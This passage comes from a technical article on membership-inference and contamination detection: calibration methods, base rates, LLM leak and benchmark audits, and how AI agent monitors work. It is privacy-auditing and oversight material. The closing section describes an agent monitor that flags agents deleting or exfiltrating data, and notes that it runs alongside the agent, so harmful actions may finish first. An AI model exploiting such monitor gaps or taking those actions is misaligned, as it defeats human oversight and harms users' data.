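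He et al. trained an image classifier on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and grouped members and non-members by the model's loss on them. Where the loss was below 0.002, calibration worked as intended and gave members the highest scores. Where the loss was between 0.002 and 1, the scores of members and non-members overlapped more than before. Where it was above 1, the scores of about half the non-members rose sharply, and some passed 7. A photograph in this last group could score above 7 only if the reference models' average loss on it was above 8, which means they gave the correct category almost no chance, while the target model did badly but not as badly as they did.

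Three made-up photographs show the problem.

| | Easy non-member | Member | Hard non-member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the target model | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| Average loss on the reference models | 0.06 | 0.80 | 2.90 |
| Calibrated score | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The calibrated score correctly ranks the easy non-member lowest but ranks the hard non-member highest, so any threshold that catches the member also flags the hard non-member. Yet the hard non-member's raw loss of 2.0 already indicated that it was not a member. A loss that high means the target model gave the correct category a probability of only 14%, which would be rare for a training photograph, since the model classified 99.8% of those correctly. Requiring both a calibrated score above 0.5 and a loss below 1 would flag only the member.

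### Two sources of error

He and colleagues give two reasons why some non-members get high calibrated scores. The first is that the reference models are trained on a limited sample of photographs, so their average loss can be a poor measure of how hard a picture is. If the target model's training data includes many pictures like the one being tested, and the reference data does not, the target model will have a lower loss on that picture even if it was not trained on it. Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2024), in *Learning-Based Difficulty Calibration for Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks*, think this is the most plausible reason. A larger pool of reference data reduces the error, but an outsider may not have one.

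The second cause is that two models trained in the same way still differ by chance. Suppose a non-member's loss varies between models with a standard deviation of σ, and the tester averages n independent reference models. Even if the reference data are perfect, the calibrated score then varies around zero with a standard deviation of

σ·√(1 + 1/n).

If σ is 0.8 and the scores follow a bell curve, the chance that a non-member scores above 0.9 is 21% with one reference model and 16% with four. It is still 13% with unlimited reference models, because averaging them does not reduce the chance variation in the target model. For an easy photograph whose loss varies by only 0.02, a score of 0.9 would almost never occur by chance. With a single threshold on the calibrated score, most false positives therefore come from items on which models disagree, and these tend to be the hard ones.

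*Leaky Students* measured this effect in language models. Its score adds up how far the tested model is ahead of every reference model at each position in a text. A model that never trained on the text will also be ahead at some positions by luck, and by more where the models disagree. To check this, the researchers scored each of eight reference models against the other seven. The score's rank correlation with disagreement was 0.33, although none of the models had trained on the texts. Subtracting a small fraction of how far the tested model fell behind reduced the correlation to 0.01.

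Subtraction can also be the wrong operation. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* assumes that difficulty multiplies the loss instead of adding to it. An item of difficulty H then has loss H·a on the target model and H·b on the reference model. The difference, H·(b − a), still grows with difficulty, but the ratio, b/a, does not depend on it. In the table above, the reference loss is 8 times the target loss for the member but only 1.45 times for the hard non-member, so ratios put these two in the right order. The paper calls the assumption idealised, and ratios can exaggerate small differences between low losses. A drop in loss from 0.001 to 0.0001 is a tenfold change, although both models were almost certain of the answer.

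### Using the raw and calibrated scores together

He and colleagues built a detector, RAPID, that learns how to combine the two scores.

1. The tester trains a shadow model on part of their own data, so they know which items are its members.
2. They train four reference models on another part, each from a different random starting point.
3. They calculate a raw and a calibrated score for every item tested on the shadow model, averaging over eight slightly altered copies of each photograph to reduce chance variation.
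4. They train a small neural network to predict membership from the two scores.
5. They calculate the same two scores for the real target model and feed them to the network.

The shadow model also lets the tester choose a threshold for a desired FPR without knowing the target's members. The table shows results for one type of classifier, VGG16.

| Test | CIFAR-10, TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
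|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | 0.0% | 0.643 | 0.1% | 0.866 |
| Calibrated loss | 1.4% | 0.629 | 2.0% | 0.750 |
| Offline LiRA, 128 reference models | 2.2% | 0.534 | 11.5% | 0.807 |
| RAPID, 4 reference models | 5.1% | 0.776 | 18.8% | 0.958 |

Calibration alone found more members at a low FPR than the raw loss, but had a lower AUROC on both datasets. RAPID did better on both measures. On CIFAR-10 it caught 2.3 times as many members as offline LiRA and took 0.58 hours instead of 13.8. At a prevalence of 1%, its likelihood ratio of 51 gives a PPV of 34%, compared with 18% for offline LiRA and 12% for the calibrated loss. At a prevalence of 0.1%, RAPID's PPV falls to about 5%.

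The improvement was smaller for BERT, a language model that He and colleagues fine-tuned to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Adding the raw loss raised the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% from 0.4% to 1.1% for the smaller version of BERT, but left it at 0.2% for the larger one. He and colleagues suggest that BERT already has a low loss on most non-members, so few hard non-members are left to correct.

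Shi and colleagues' detector, LDC-MIA, uses the same idea with more information. Its neural network receives the raw score, the calibrated score and the photograph's category. LDC-MIA also divides the calibrated score by the number of similar photographs in the tester's own data, to lower the scores of non-members that resemble many training items. It needs only one shadow model and one reference model. On CIFAR-10, at an FPR of 1%, it caught 9.1% of members, while the calibrated loss caught 3.3%. LiRA caught 7.1% with 16 models and 21.3% with 256, but extra models did not improve LDC-MIA.

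When Shi and colleagues removed one input at a time, performance fell most without the calibrated score. Removing the raw score lowered the TPR at every FPR, and removing the category lowered it mainly at low FPRs. They report that on CINIC-10, a larger collection of similar photographs, the detector found 53% of members with a precision of 80%. Half of the photographs in that test were members, so a precision of 80% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only 4. At a prevalence of 1%, that likelihood ratio would give a precision of about 4%.

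### What later tests found

Later papers that ran RAPID as a baseline found smaller gains. For a ResNet50 classifier on CIFAR-10, He and colleagues had reported a TPR of 3.3% for RAPID at an FPR of 0.1%, compared with 1.2% for the calibrated loss. *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) reports 1.34% for RAPID and 1.03% for the calibrated loss on the same type of classifier. In *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (2025), both figures are 0.74%, so adding the raw loss made no difference. Neither paper presents this as a failed replication, and the experiments differ in detail. Some variation is also normal. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (Wang and Baracaldo, 2025) found significant disparities between different leak detectors, and even between separate runs of the same one.

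A broader test suggests why the raw loss helps only in some cases. *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (Brännvall, 2026) rebuilds RAPID and compares it with other detectors on 12 dataset-model combinations, using 64 reference models that had not trained on the tested item. The table shows the average TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

| Calibrated score | Alone | Combined with the raw loss |
|---|---|---|
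| Correction for the item's average only | 4.1% | 9.1% |
| Offline LiRA, which also models variation | 9.3% | 7.5% |
| Brännvall's method, with a steadier estimate of variation | 11.7% | 11.8% |

The raw loss more than doubled the TPR of the simplest score but did not help the other two. Brännvall suggests that the raw loss works largely as a substitute for measuring how much an item's score varies between models. This fits the second cause that He and colleagues identified. If the scores of hard items vary more, a high raw loss indicates that the calibrated score is unreliable, but this is redundant in a detector that already measures the variation.

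He et al. had found the opposite for LiRA, whose TPR rose from 2.2% to 4.5% when they added the raw loss. The difference may come from the reference data. Brännvall trained all models on random halves of the same collection, while the reference and target models in He et al. shared no training data, which is usually closer to an outsider's position. He et al. argue that overlap makes calibrated scores more accurate, which would leave fewer errors for the raw loss to correct.

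Brännvall's own method steadies the variance estimates that weaken LiRA when there are few reference models. Apart from a small adjustment, it uses a weighted average,

variance used = (w · typical variance + n · item's own variance) / (w + n),

where n is the number of reference models and w sets how much the typical variance counts. With few models, every item gets nearly the same variance. With many, each item gets its own. The original LiRA switches abruptly from one to the other at 64 models.

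A hard non-member can pass offline LiRA's one-sided test by chance, so the proxy method in *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* also checks whether the score is typical of a member. None of its reference models trained on the item, so it uses their scores for similar items that they did train on. If members usually have losses near zero, a loss of 2.0 is as untypical of members as of non-members, and the likelihood ratio stays low. On CIFAR-10, this method caught 3.3% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, compared with 0.8% for offline LiRA.

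### When difficulty predicts membership

All these repairs try to estimate more accurately how strongly an item's score points to membership. They do not address a second problem, which is that difficulty may itself be a clue to membership. For an item of difficulty d and score s, Bayes' theorem gives

posterior odds = prior odds(d) × likelihood ratio(s, given d).

Difficulty calibration estimates the second factor but leaves out the first, the prior. This omission does not matter if members are equally common at every difficulty, as they are when researchers split a dataset at random. Outside such experiments, members may be more common at some difficulties than at others. The age-specific PSA limits also left out the prior.

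A widely copied text is a likely example. Models predict it easily, and a company that gathers training data from the web needs to find only one of its copies. Suppose the company collects any given page with a probability of 0.1%, independently of the others. A text with n copies then enters the training data with probability

1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which is 0.1% for a single copy and 63% for 1,000 copies. The next table combines these priors with the two likelihood ratios from the earlier LiRA example, 1.07 for an easy item and 25.5 for a hard one.

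| | Text with 1,000 copies | Text with one copy |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of membership | 63% | 0.1% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.07 | 25.5 |
| Posterior probability of membership | 65% | 2.5% |

The calibrated score ranks the rare text far above the copied one, although the copied text is 26 times as likely to be in the training data. Which ranking is better depends on the purpose. A privacy auditor wants to know what the model itself reveals, so the likelihood ratio is the right measure. Someone checking whether a model has already seen a benchmark question needs the posterior probability, which requires combining the likelihood ratio with the prior.

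*Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* states that an item is more likely than not to be a member if its likelihood ratio exceeds the odds against its membership. The ratio must exceed 0.58 for the text with 1,000 copies and 999 for the text with one copy.

RAPID adds the raw loss, but this does not restore the prior. Its neural network learns from a random split in which hard and easy items are equally likely to be members, so it can learn only how the raw loss corrects errors in the calibrated score. LDC-MIA divides by the number of similar items, which may even counteract the prior. This lowers positive scores for common items, which may be the most likely members in a web crawl.

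The tester therefore needs a separate estimate of the prevalence at each difficulty. One source is outside evidence, such as the number of copies of a text on the web. Another is the detector's own results. If it flags a share r of the items in a group, then r = π·TPR + (1−π)·FPR, and solving for the prevalence gives

π = (r − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Estimating prevalence by correcting the share of flagged items for the detector's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) works poorly when members are rare. Suppose the true prevalence is 0.1% and the TPR is 50%. If the tester believes the FPR is 0.1% but it is really 0.15%, the estimated prevalence is 0.2%, twice the true value. Such an error is most likely on hard items, because their reference scores are the least reliable.

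### Equal error rates, unequal reliability

Even a detector that works equally well at all difficulty levels would not be equally trustworthy across them. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) studied tools that estimate whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Critics had accused these tools of bias, and people on different sides defined fairness differently. Chouldechova showed that several of these definitions cannot all hold when reoffending is more common in one group than in another.

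The result follows from the earlier equation for the required FPR, which relates FPR, TPR, PPV and prevalence. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR but different prevalence, their PPVs must differ, except in extreme cases such as a detector with no false positives. The same is true of difficulty groups. Suppose a detector has a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 0.1% for both common and rare texts, and the tester checks 100,000 of each.

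| | Common texts | Rare texts |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of members | 1% | 0.1% |
| True flags | 500 | 50 |
| False flags | 99 | 100 |
| PPV | 83% | 33% |

A non-member has the same chance of a false flag in either group, but a flag is wrong one time in six for common texts and two times in three for rare ones. If the tester reports only the combined PPV, 73%, the author of a rare text will trust a flag far too much, and the developer may face an unfounded accusation.

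The imbalance is worse if calibration also makes more errors on hard items. Suppose the FPR is 0.01% for common texts and 0.19% for rare ones, which still averages about 0.1%. The PPV is then 98% for common texts and 21% for rare ones. People with unusual records would be the most likely to receive a false alarm, and they may also have the most reason to worry about a leak.

### Separate thresholds for each group

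Setting a stricter threshold for the group in which members are rarer can equalise the PPV, but it also means detecting fewer of that group's members. The table below assumes that the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, placed so that one threshold gives a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 0.1%.

| Rule | Group | TPR | FPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same threshold | Common | 50% | 0.1% | 83% |
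| | Rare | 50% | 0.1% | 33% |
| Equal PPV | Common | 50% | 0.1% | 83% |
| | Rare | 19% | 0.004% | 83% |
| Flag whatever is more likely than not a member | Common | 52% | 0.12% | 81% |
| | Rare | 25% | 0.008% | 76% |

With equal PPVs, a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but the detector now misses 81 of the 100 leaked rare texts instead of 50. False alarms fall to about 4 among the rare texts but stay at 99 among the common ones, so a common non-member is now about 26 times as likely to be falsely flagged as a rare one. Chouldechova describes the same effect in criminal justice, where a tool with unequal error rates can lead to harsher treatment of one group.

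The last rule makes the fewest errors if a missed member and a false flag count equally. It does not equalise the TPR, FPR or PPV. If a false flag does more harm than a missed member, both thresholds should be stricter. Changing the threshold cannot give rare texts a PPV of 83% while keeping their TPR at 50% or more. The detector would need better evidence to reduce their FPR to 0.01%, a tenth of its current value, at that TPR.

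Separate thresholds do help when non-members in one group score higher than those in another, because a common threshold then gives the groups different FPRs. Shi and colleagues show that a threshold that works well for aeroplanes produces many false positives for deer and cats, so they give their network the category. In the earlier test on OLMo 2, separate lists for each type of document recovered many members for a similar reason. Both changes improve how the detector uses its scores, and would even if members were equally common in every group.

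Group thresholds also require more data, because the tester has to know the prevalence in each group, at least roughly, and verify the FPR in each group separately. By the 3/n rule, confirming an FPR of 0.1% takes about 3,000 non-members without a false positive. Confirming the 0.004% in the table takes about 78,000, all of them rare texts that the tester knows were not in the training data.

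## Leak detection in large language models

It is hard to find texts known to be outside a large language model's training data, because developers collect trillions of words from the web and rarely list what they collected. People usually run leak detectors on these models to find out whether the developer trained on a particular text, as an author or a patient might, or whether a benchmark's questions leaked into the training data, which matters to someone comparing models.

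### What prevalence means for texts and benchmarks

For private or copyrighted texts, prevalence is the share of members among the texts that people might ask about. Outsiders can only guess at this share, which may be close to 100% for popular web pages and close to zero for unpublished letters.

It is also unclear what counts as a member. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) studied the Pile, a public collection of training text with a held-out portion. They measured what share of the seven-word sequences in held-out documents also occur in the training portion. The average was 32.5% for Wikipedia articles and 76.9% for computer code from GitHub. So a model may have trained on much of a document in pieces without training on the document itself.

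Prevalence in a benchmark is the share of its questions that the model trained on. A benchmark usually circulates as a single file, so its questions tend to leak together, and prevalence may be near 0% or near 100%. An auditor therefore has to estimate both the chance that any questions leaked and how many did.

*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) treats judging one document, judging a whole collection and finding the suspicious part of a collection as separate problems. They are separate because evidence about a collection can be of little use in judging its parts. If a developer trained on 5% of a newspaper's articles, a test may correctly flag the newspaper, but any given article was still probably not used.

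### Cheap stand-ins for difficulty

Each of LiRA's reference models would take about as much compute to train as the model under test, so most detectors for language models estimate difficulty in ways that take less compute. A language model predicts a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its loss on the text is its average loss over the tokens.

One correction divides the loss by the text's length after compression with zlib, a standard program that shortens repeated strings. A list that repeats one line compresses to very little, so the division stops it from looking memorised just because it is repetitive. But zlib uses only the text itself, so a stock phrase with no internal repetition compresses about as badly as a sentence nobody has written before.

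Another correction subtracts a smaller language model's loss on the same text. The smaller model has also learned common phrases, so the subtraction removes most of their advantage. But if the smaller model also trained on the text in question, the subtraction removes the evidence of membership too.

Min-K%, which Weijia Shi and colleagues proposed in 2023, averages the loss over only the least likely tokens in a text, such as the bottom 20%. Most words in any text are easy to predict, so their loss is weak evidence of whether the model trained on it. An unseen text usually also contains a few very surprising words, and training on the text would make them less surprising. Min-K% leaves out a text's easy words, but it doesn't account for some texts having harder words than others.

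Its successor, Min-K%++, addresses this by subtracting from each token's loss the average loss under the model's predicted probabilities at that position, then dividing by the standard deviation. An unlikely token then counts for less where the model's predictions were spread over many tokens.

The table compares two made-up texts of similar length. One is a standard legal notice from a document outside the model's training data, and the other is an odd sentence from a letter in the training data. For every score, a lower value suggests membership.

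| | Legal notice (non-member) | Letter (member) | Ranks the letter as likelier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.30 | 2.40 | No |
| Loss divided by compressed length (90 and 100 bytes) | 0.003 | 0.024 | No |
| Loss minus a smaller model's loss (0.35 and 3.60) | −0.05 | −1.20 | Yes |
| Min-K%: loss on the least likely fifth of tokens | 1.20 | 5.50 | No |
| Min-K%++: the same, relative to expected losses of 0.90 and 6.00 with standard deviations of 0.90 and 1.80 | 0.33 | −0.28 | Yes |

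On real data, these corrections improve the overall ranking more than they improve detection at a strict threshold. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) used several scores to separate whole datasets that 11 open models had trained on from datasets they had not. The AUROC was 0.585 for the loss, 0.599 for Min-K% and 0.759 for zlib. But at an FPR of 5%, the loss detected 12.0% of the training datasets, Min-K% 13.4% and zlib 14.7%.

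*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for individual Enron emails. For an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on some of the emails, correcting the loss with a reference model raised the AUROC from 0.674 to 0.739, but the TPR at an FPR of 1% fell slightly, from 2.9% to 2.7%. The paper's own score had an AUROC of 0.886 and a TPR of 3.3% at the same FPR. If 1% of the emails an auditor checked were members, about 3% of that score's flags would be correct.

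### Results on pretraining data

Leaks are harder to detect from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, than from fine-tuning, because pretraining usually covers each text about once, while fine-tuning often repeats a small dataset several times. Duan and colleagues tested five scores on the Pythia models, an open family trained on the Pile. They drew members from the Pile's training portion and non-members from its held-out portion. For the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, the AUROC over the whole Pile was 0.513 for the loss, 0.515 for zlib, 0.521 for Min-K% and 0.558 for a reference model. GitHub code was the only individual source with values above 0.6.

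They attribute the poor results to the amount of training data, the single pass over it, and the overlap between members and non-members. Most of the reference models they tried also worked badly, and combining them didn't help. A reference model should be trained on similar texts but not the same ones, which is hard to arrange when every developer collects text from the same web.

Earlier papers had reported much better results, with AUROCs of around 0.8. Many of them had used texts published after the model's training as non-members, which a detector can distinguish from older texts by their dates and topics. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) found that simple classifiers separated members from non-members in these test sets better than the published detectors did, without using the model at all. They did so even on some test sets whose creators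 had tried to remove such differences. An FPR measured on newer texts may therefore greatly understate the FPR for older texts that were not in the training data.

One way to check for this problem is to repeat the test on a "blind" model, whose training data included none of the texts. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does this for models that analyse tables. Any success the test has on the blind model must come from differences between the datasets, so only its additional success on the real target is evidence that the target was trained on the data.

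The weak results on the Pile could have meant that the detectors were too crude or that little information leaked from the models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, investigated this by running LiRA in full. They trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and used 128 reference models for most attacks. When they trained each model for one pass over an amount of text suited to its size, the AUROC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. It did not rise steadily with size, and was only 0.553 for the largest model.

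Half of the candidate texts were members of the training set. Of the 1,000 texts that scored highest for a model with 140 million parameters, 713 were members and 287 were not. The likelihood ratio was therefore about 2.5, compared with 84 for LiRA on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If 1% of candidates were members, only about 2.4% of the texts flagged this way would be members.

Repeating the training data makes leaks easier to find overall. In a separate experiment, the AUROC for a model of the same size rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. At very low FPRs, however, the TPR sometimes fell with additional passes.

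Unusual text is also easier to detect. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* describes a version of LiRA that accounts for how the losses on different tokens in a text vary together. It was tested on a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, fine-tuned on conversations for seven passes over the data. At an FPR of 0.01%, one variant of the attack found more than 95% of inserted sequences of random tokens but far fewer of the ordinary conversations. In the best case, the new version found 87.5 times as many members as LiRA did using only the loss on the whole text.

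As of late 2026, detectors can find some texts that a model was trained on repeatedly, and they find strange texts more readily than ordinary ones. They can't reliably identify an ordinary document that appeared only once in the pretraining data. Even the nearly ideal reference model in the earlier OLMo 2 test found few of the inserted documents. Training hundreds of reference copies of a frontier model is too expensive, so nobody knows how well LiRA would work on one.

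### When no comparable non-members exist

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that a better score would not solve the problem for a writer who wants to prove a leak to a judge. The writer has to show that the detector would rarely flag the text if the developer had left it out of the training data. This false positive rate is a probability over training runs without the text. The writer doesn't know the rest of the training data and can't afford to repeat the training, so they have to estimate the rate from other texts.

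Texts published after training differ from the training texts in date and topic. Texts from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but they can support claims only about that short period. The official cutoff may also be inaccurate, and the developer may have collected the source of these texts years before it.

Unpublished drafts seem more promising, because the author knows that the developer never had them. But the final version is usually more polished, which may make it easier to predict. Publication also affects what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on reviews and fan pages, but not on the books, would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability than "Leo Osborne". A reference model would correct for this only if it had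 been trained on the same reviews and fan pages, but not on the books.

By this argument, nobody can guarantee a low false positive rate in this situation. An unusually low loss may still be some evidence of training, but the author can't say how strong that evidence is, and the developer can plausibly deny the claim.

#### Canaries, watermarks and extraction

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof. For the first, the author plants a canary, a randomly generated string, in a page before publishing it. Suppose the author draws the string from N equally likely possibilities and hides it in the page's code. Later, the author ranks all N strings by the model's loss and flags the page if the planted string is among the k lowest. If the model never trained on the page or anything influenced by the canary, the planted string is no more likely than the others to rank that low, so

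FPR ≤ k/N.

A random nine-digit number planted in a page has a billion possible values. A test that flags the page only if the model ranks that number among the 1,000 most likely values has an FPR of at most one in a million, and it needs no reference model or comparable non-member pages. Some numbers are easier to predict than others, but a number drawn at random is as likely to be hard as easy. If the test caught half of all copied pages and the prior probability of copying was 1%, a flag would be correct 99.98% of the time.

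A canary can't help with pages that are already public, and a developer may remove hidden text when cleaning the data. Random strings are unusually easy to memorise, so finding a canary shows that the developer used the page, but not that the model remembers the article on it.

The second kind of proof is a watermark. The author uses software that slightly favours a randomly chosen set of words, and later tests whether the model favours them too. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that this works when as little as 5% of the training text carries the watermark. That may be realistic for fine-tuning, but few authors could supply 5% of a pretraining dataset.

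The third is extraction, which means getting the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage. A model is very unlikely to do this by chance, but most members can't be extracted. Hayes and colleagues estimated that even the easiest of their 713 correctly identified members would take more than 230,000 attempts to extract with 90% confidence.

#### Held-out twins and access to training records

An author can also write two equally good versions of a text, publish one at random and keep the other private. Choosing at random avoids the problem with drafts, which are usually worse than the published version. Randomizing doesn't help if other people quote or discuss the published version, so it suits obscure texts and private records better than famous books.

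A developer has much better options. It can set aside a random sample of documents before training and measure the false positive rate on them, or search the training data for the text. A search finds exact copies without statistics but can miss paraphrases. Outsiders depend on the developer for these checks, or on a court or regulator that can inspect the records.

### Pooling evidence over many items

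A publisher may only need to know whether a developer used its collection, not which articles. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that membership inference works on language models, but only when it tests many documents at once. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) proposes a three-step test of this kind, in which a trusted third party gets access to the model's token probabilities to settle an author's claim.

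1. Calculate several membership scores, such as the loss and the zlib score, for the suspect texts and for similar texts that the model never saw.
2. Use part of both sets to learn which combination of the scores best separates them.
3. Apply that combination to the remaining texts, and test whether the suspect texts look more like members on average than the unseen ones.

Pooling works because random differences between items partly cancel, whereas an effect of training pushes every member's score in the same direction. Suppose training shifts each item's score by d standard deviations, and the model trained on a share α of the m items. The average then shifts by α·d, while its standard error is about 1/√m, so the shift measured in standard errors is

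z = α·d·√m.

If d = 0.1 on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, a leaked question would score higher than an unseen one only 53% of the time, so the score is almost useless for judging a single question. If all 1,000 leaked, however, the average score would shift by 3.2 standard errors, which would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 audits. This assumes that the auditor knows the average for unseen questions exactly. If the auditor has to estimate it from another 1,000 questions, the shift is 2.2 standard errors, which would happen by chance about 1.3% of the time.

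A partial leak is much harder to detect. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the smallest share that an audit would detect 80% of the time with an FPR of 5%:

α = 2.486 / (d·√m).

The next table applies it to 1,000 questions, again with a known average for unseen questions. The AUROC column assumes bell-shaped scores.

| Shift per leaked question (d) | AUROC for one question | Smallest detectable share of 1,000 questions |
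|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 16% |
| 1.0 | 0.76 | 8% |

Shihab and colleagues found that the formula is too optimistic for small audits. In nine settings that passed their validity checks, they used it to choose sample sizes that should have detected 80% of leaks, but the audits detected between 1% and 74%. Choosing the sample size by simulating the actual test worked much better. Some methods also need the developer to have trained on a large share of the samples for other reasons. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes a test that doesn't need token probabilities, but it can fail if that share is below half.

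#### Tests of question order

In 2024, Yonatan Oren and colleagues proposed a test that does not require unseen questions. If a developer trained a model on a benchmark's file, the model may predict the questions better in their published order than in a random order. The auditor calculates the model's loss on the published order and on a number of random shuffles, such as 99. If the published order was arbitrary and the model was not trained on it, that order has a 1% chance of having the lowest loss of the 100.

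Every ordering contains the same questions, so their difficulty largely cancels. But the test fails if the benchmark's creators sorted the questions by topic or difficulty, because that order may be easier to predict even without a leak. It also misses a leak if the developer shuffled the questions before training or collected them separately.

#### Small biases also accumulate

Pooling scores across questions makes any consistent difference clearer, whether or not training caused it. If the suspect questions are easier than the unseen ones by 0.1 standard deviations, the average over 1,000 questions shifts by 3.2 standard errors even without a leak, and adding more questions makes this false alarm more convincing.

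Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, found such errors in practice. They tested three detection methods on 25 models, and 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct. On the Pile, where the unseen texts were well matched, dataset inference gave 28 correct results out of 32, with four missed leaks and no false alarms. They also tested it on three sizes of OLMo 2, using three benchmarks that are each split into a training part and a test part. It flagged the training parts of all three benchmarks at every size, but the developer had trained on only one of those parts, so six of the nine flags were false. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the two parts of a benchmark may differ in difficulty, style or construction.

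Another method replaces the missing unseen texts with synthetic ones written by a second language model. When that model learned from 2,000 documents per dataset, its imitations were so poor that a classifier could usually tell them from the real texts, and only 12 of 32 results were correct. When it learned from nearly the full datasets, 23 of 32 were correct, but most benchmarks are too small to provide that much text.

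The base-rate problem also affects tests of whole datasets. Zarzecki and colleagues flagged a dataset when the p-value was below 0.1, which allows an FPR of 10%. If a developer had trained on 5% of the datasets that an auditor checks, and the test caught 80% of those, only 30% of its flags would be correct, even if the test were unbiased. Since a pooled test can have strong evidence, a stricter threshold may reduce its TPR only slightly. At an FPR of 0.1% and the same TPR, 98% of flags would be correct.

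Many providers of commercial models don't reveal token probabilities, which makes leaks harder to detect. Lau and colleagues developed a test that needs only the model's most likely next token. It checks whether showing the model related documents first helps or hurts its predictions. Related documents usually help with unseen text but can disrupt the recall of memorised text. On the 11 open models, the test separated training datasets from later ones with an AUROC of 0.952, although differences between older and newer texts may account for part of this result.

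The audit gave no clear results on five commercial models. Two Claude models usually replied as assistants instead of continuing the text, which made the audit unreliable. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, the datasets that Lau and colleagues expected to be in the training data scored close to datasets from 2026. They think such tests lose sensitivity as models improve, because context can barely help or hurt a model that already predicts nearly everything correctly.

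### Contamination tests that use question difficulty

Benchmark auditors can also look at whether a model's answers are right. A leaked question should be easier than it would otherwise be, so auditors need an estimate of its normal difficulty. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer is

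P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−b)),

where θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. More detailed versions add a guessing rate, the chance that even a very weak test-taker answers correctly.

*Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) treats unusually high guessing rates as a warning of possible leaks, since weak models may have memorised the answers. A question whose wording gives away the answer would also have a high guessing rate. *BenchMarker* (2026) uses web searches to find leaked multiple-choice questions. In results from ten models, these questions were easier than others and worse at distinguishing strong models from weak ones. Memorisation could explain this, but easy questions may also be more likely to appear on many websites.

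Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, separate memorisation from difficulty by comparing each question with a paraphrase. A model should do better on the original only if it memorised the published wording. But paraphrasing can itself change the difficulty. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, even clean models scored about 21 percentage points lower on the paraphrases. Xiao and Cheng therefore subtract a clean Llama 2 model's gap from the gap of each model they test. Without this correction, nearly every model would have appeared contaminated on that benchmark.

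They checked the method on copies of Llama 2 that other researchers had deliberately fine-tuned on benchmark questions. Training on the test questions raised the corrected gap by 18.7 points on average, and the method flagged 75% of those models. It flagged neither of the two models trained only on legitimate practice questions, for which the average gap was −1.2 points. With so few of these models, the false positive rate could be as high as 78% at 95% confidence.

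Xiao and Cheng then applied the test to 47 public models on four benchmarks. Only three of the 188 model-benchmark combinations showed signs, on both the paraphrases and a set of newly written questions, that the model had gained more from leaks than other models had. The models ranked in almost the same order on the paraphrases as on the original questions, with a rank correlation of 0.997. The models are from the period of Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, so these results don't show how common leaks are in current models.

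Results on single questions were less reliable evidence of leaks. The method flagged 215 of 3,691 questions as possibly leaked, but Xiao and Cheng attribute these flags to unusually hard paraphrases rather than to memorisation by particular models. The correction removed the average effect of paraphrasing on each benchmark, but not the differences in that effect between questions.

The test also missed models trained on the paraphrases, and these models had a corrected gap of −9.1 points. Comparing the paraphrases with the newly written questions revealed the leak. Training on paraphrases can leave clear traces in a model. When Shihab and colleagues trained a small model on benchmark questions, exact copies shifted its scores by about 1.0 standard deviations and paraphrases by 0.7. Training on the answers alone had no measurable effect.

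Xiao and Cheng's correction also depends on Llama 2 not having trained on the same questions as the other models. If it had, subtracting its gap would hide the leak in all of them.

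## Monitors that watch AI agents and conversations

An auditor usually runs a leak detector once, on a fixed list of texts. A monitor continuously checks an AI system's activity, nearly all of which is harmless. The false positive rate therefore largely determines how many alerts people have to read and how often legitimate work stops.

### What a monitor reads and what follows a flag

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a documentation page for developers, describes a monitor for agents that run on the company's models. It checks an agent's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent has misunderstood its instructions in a way that could do harm, such as by deleting data or sending sensitive data somewhere. The agent keeps working during these checks, so it may finish a harmful action before the monitor raises an alert. The alert gives at most a category of concern, with no transcript.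 The monitor can also stop the conversation for some types of request, and developers have no general way to resume it. OpenAI tells developers to have someone compare the agent's actions with the intended work, because a flag does not prove that the agent acted against its instructions.

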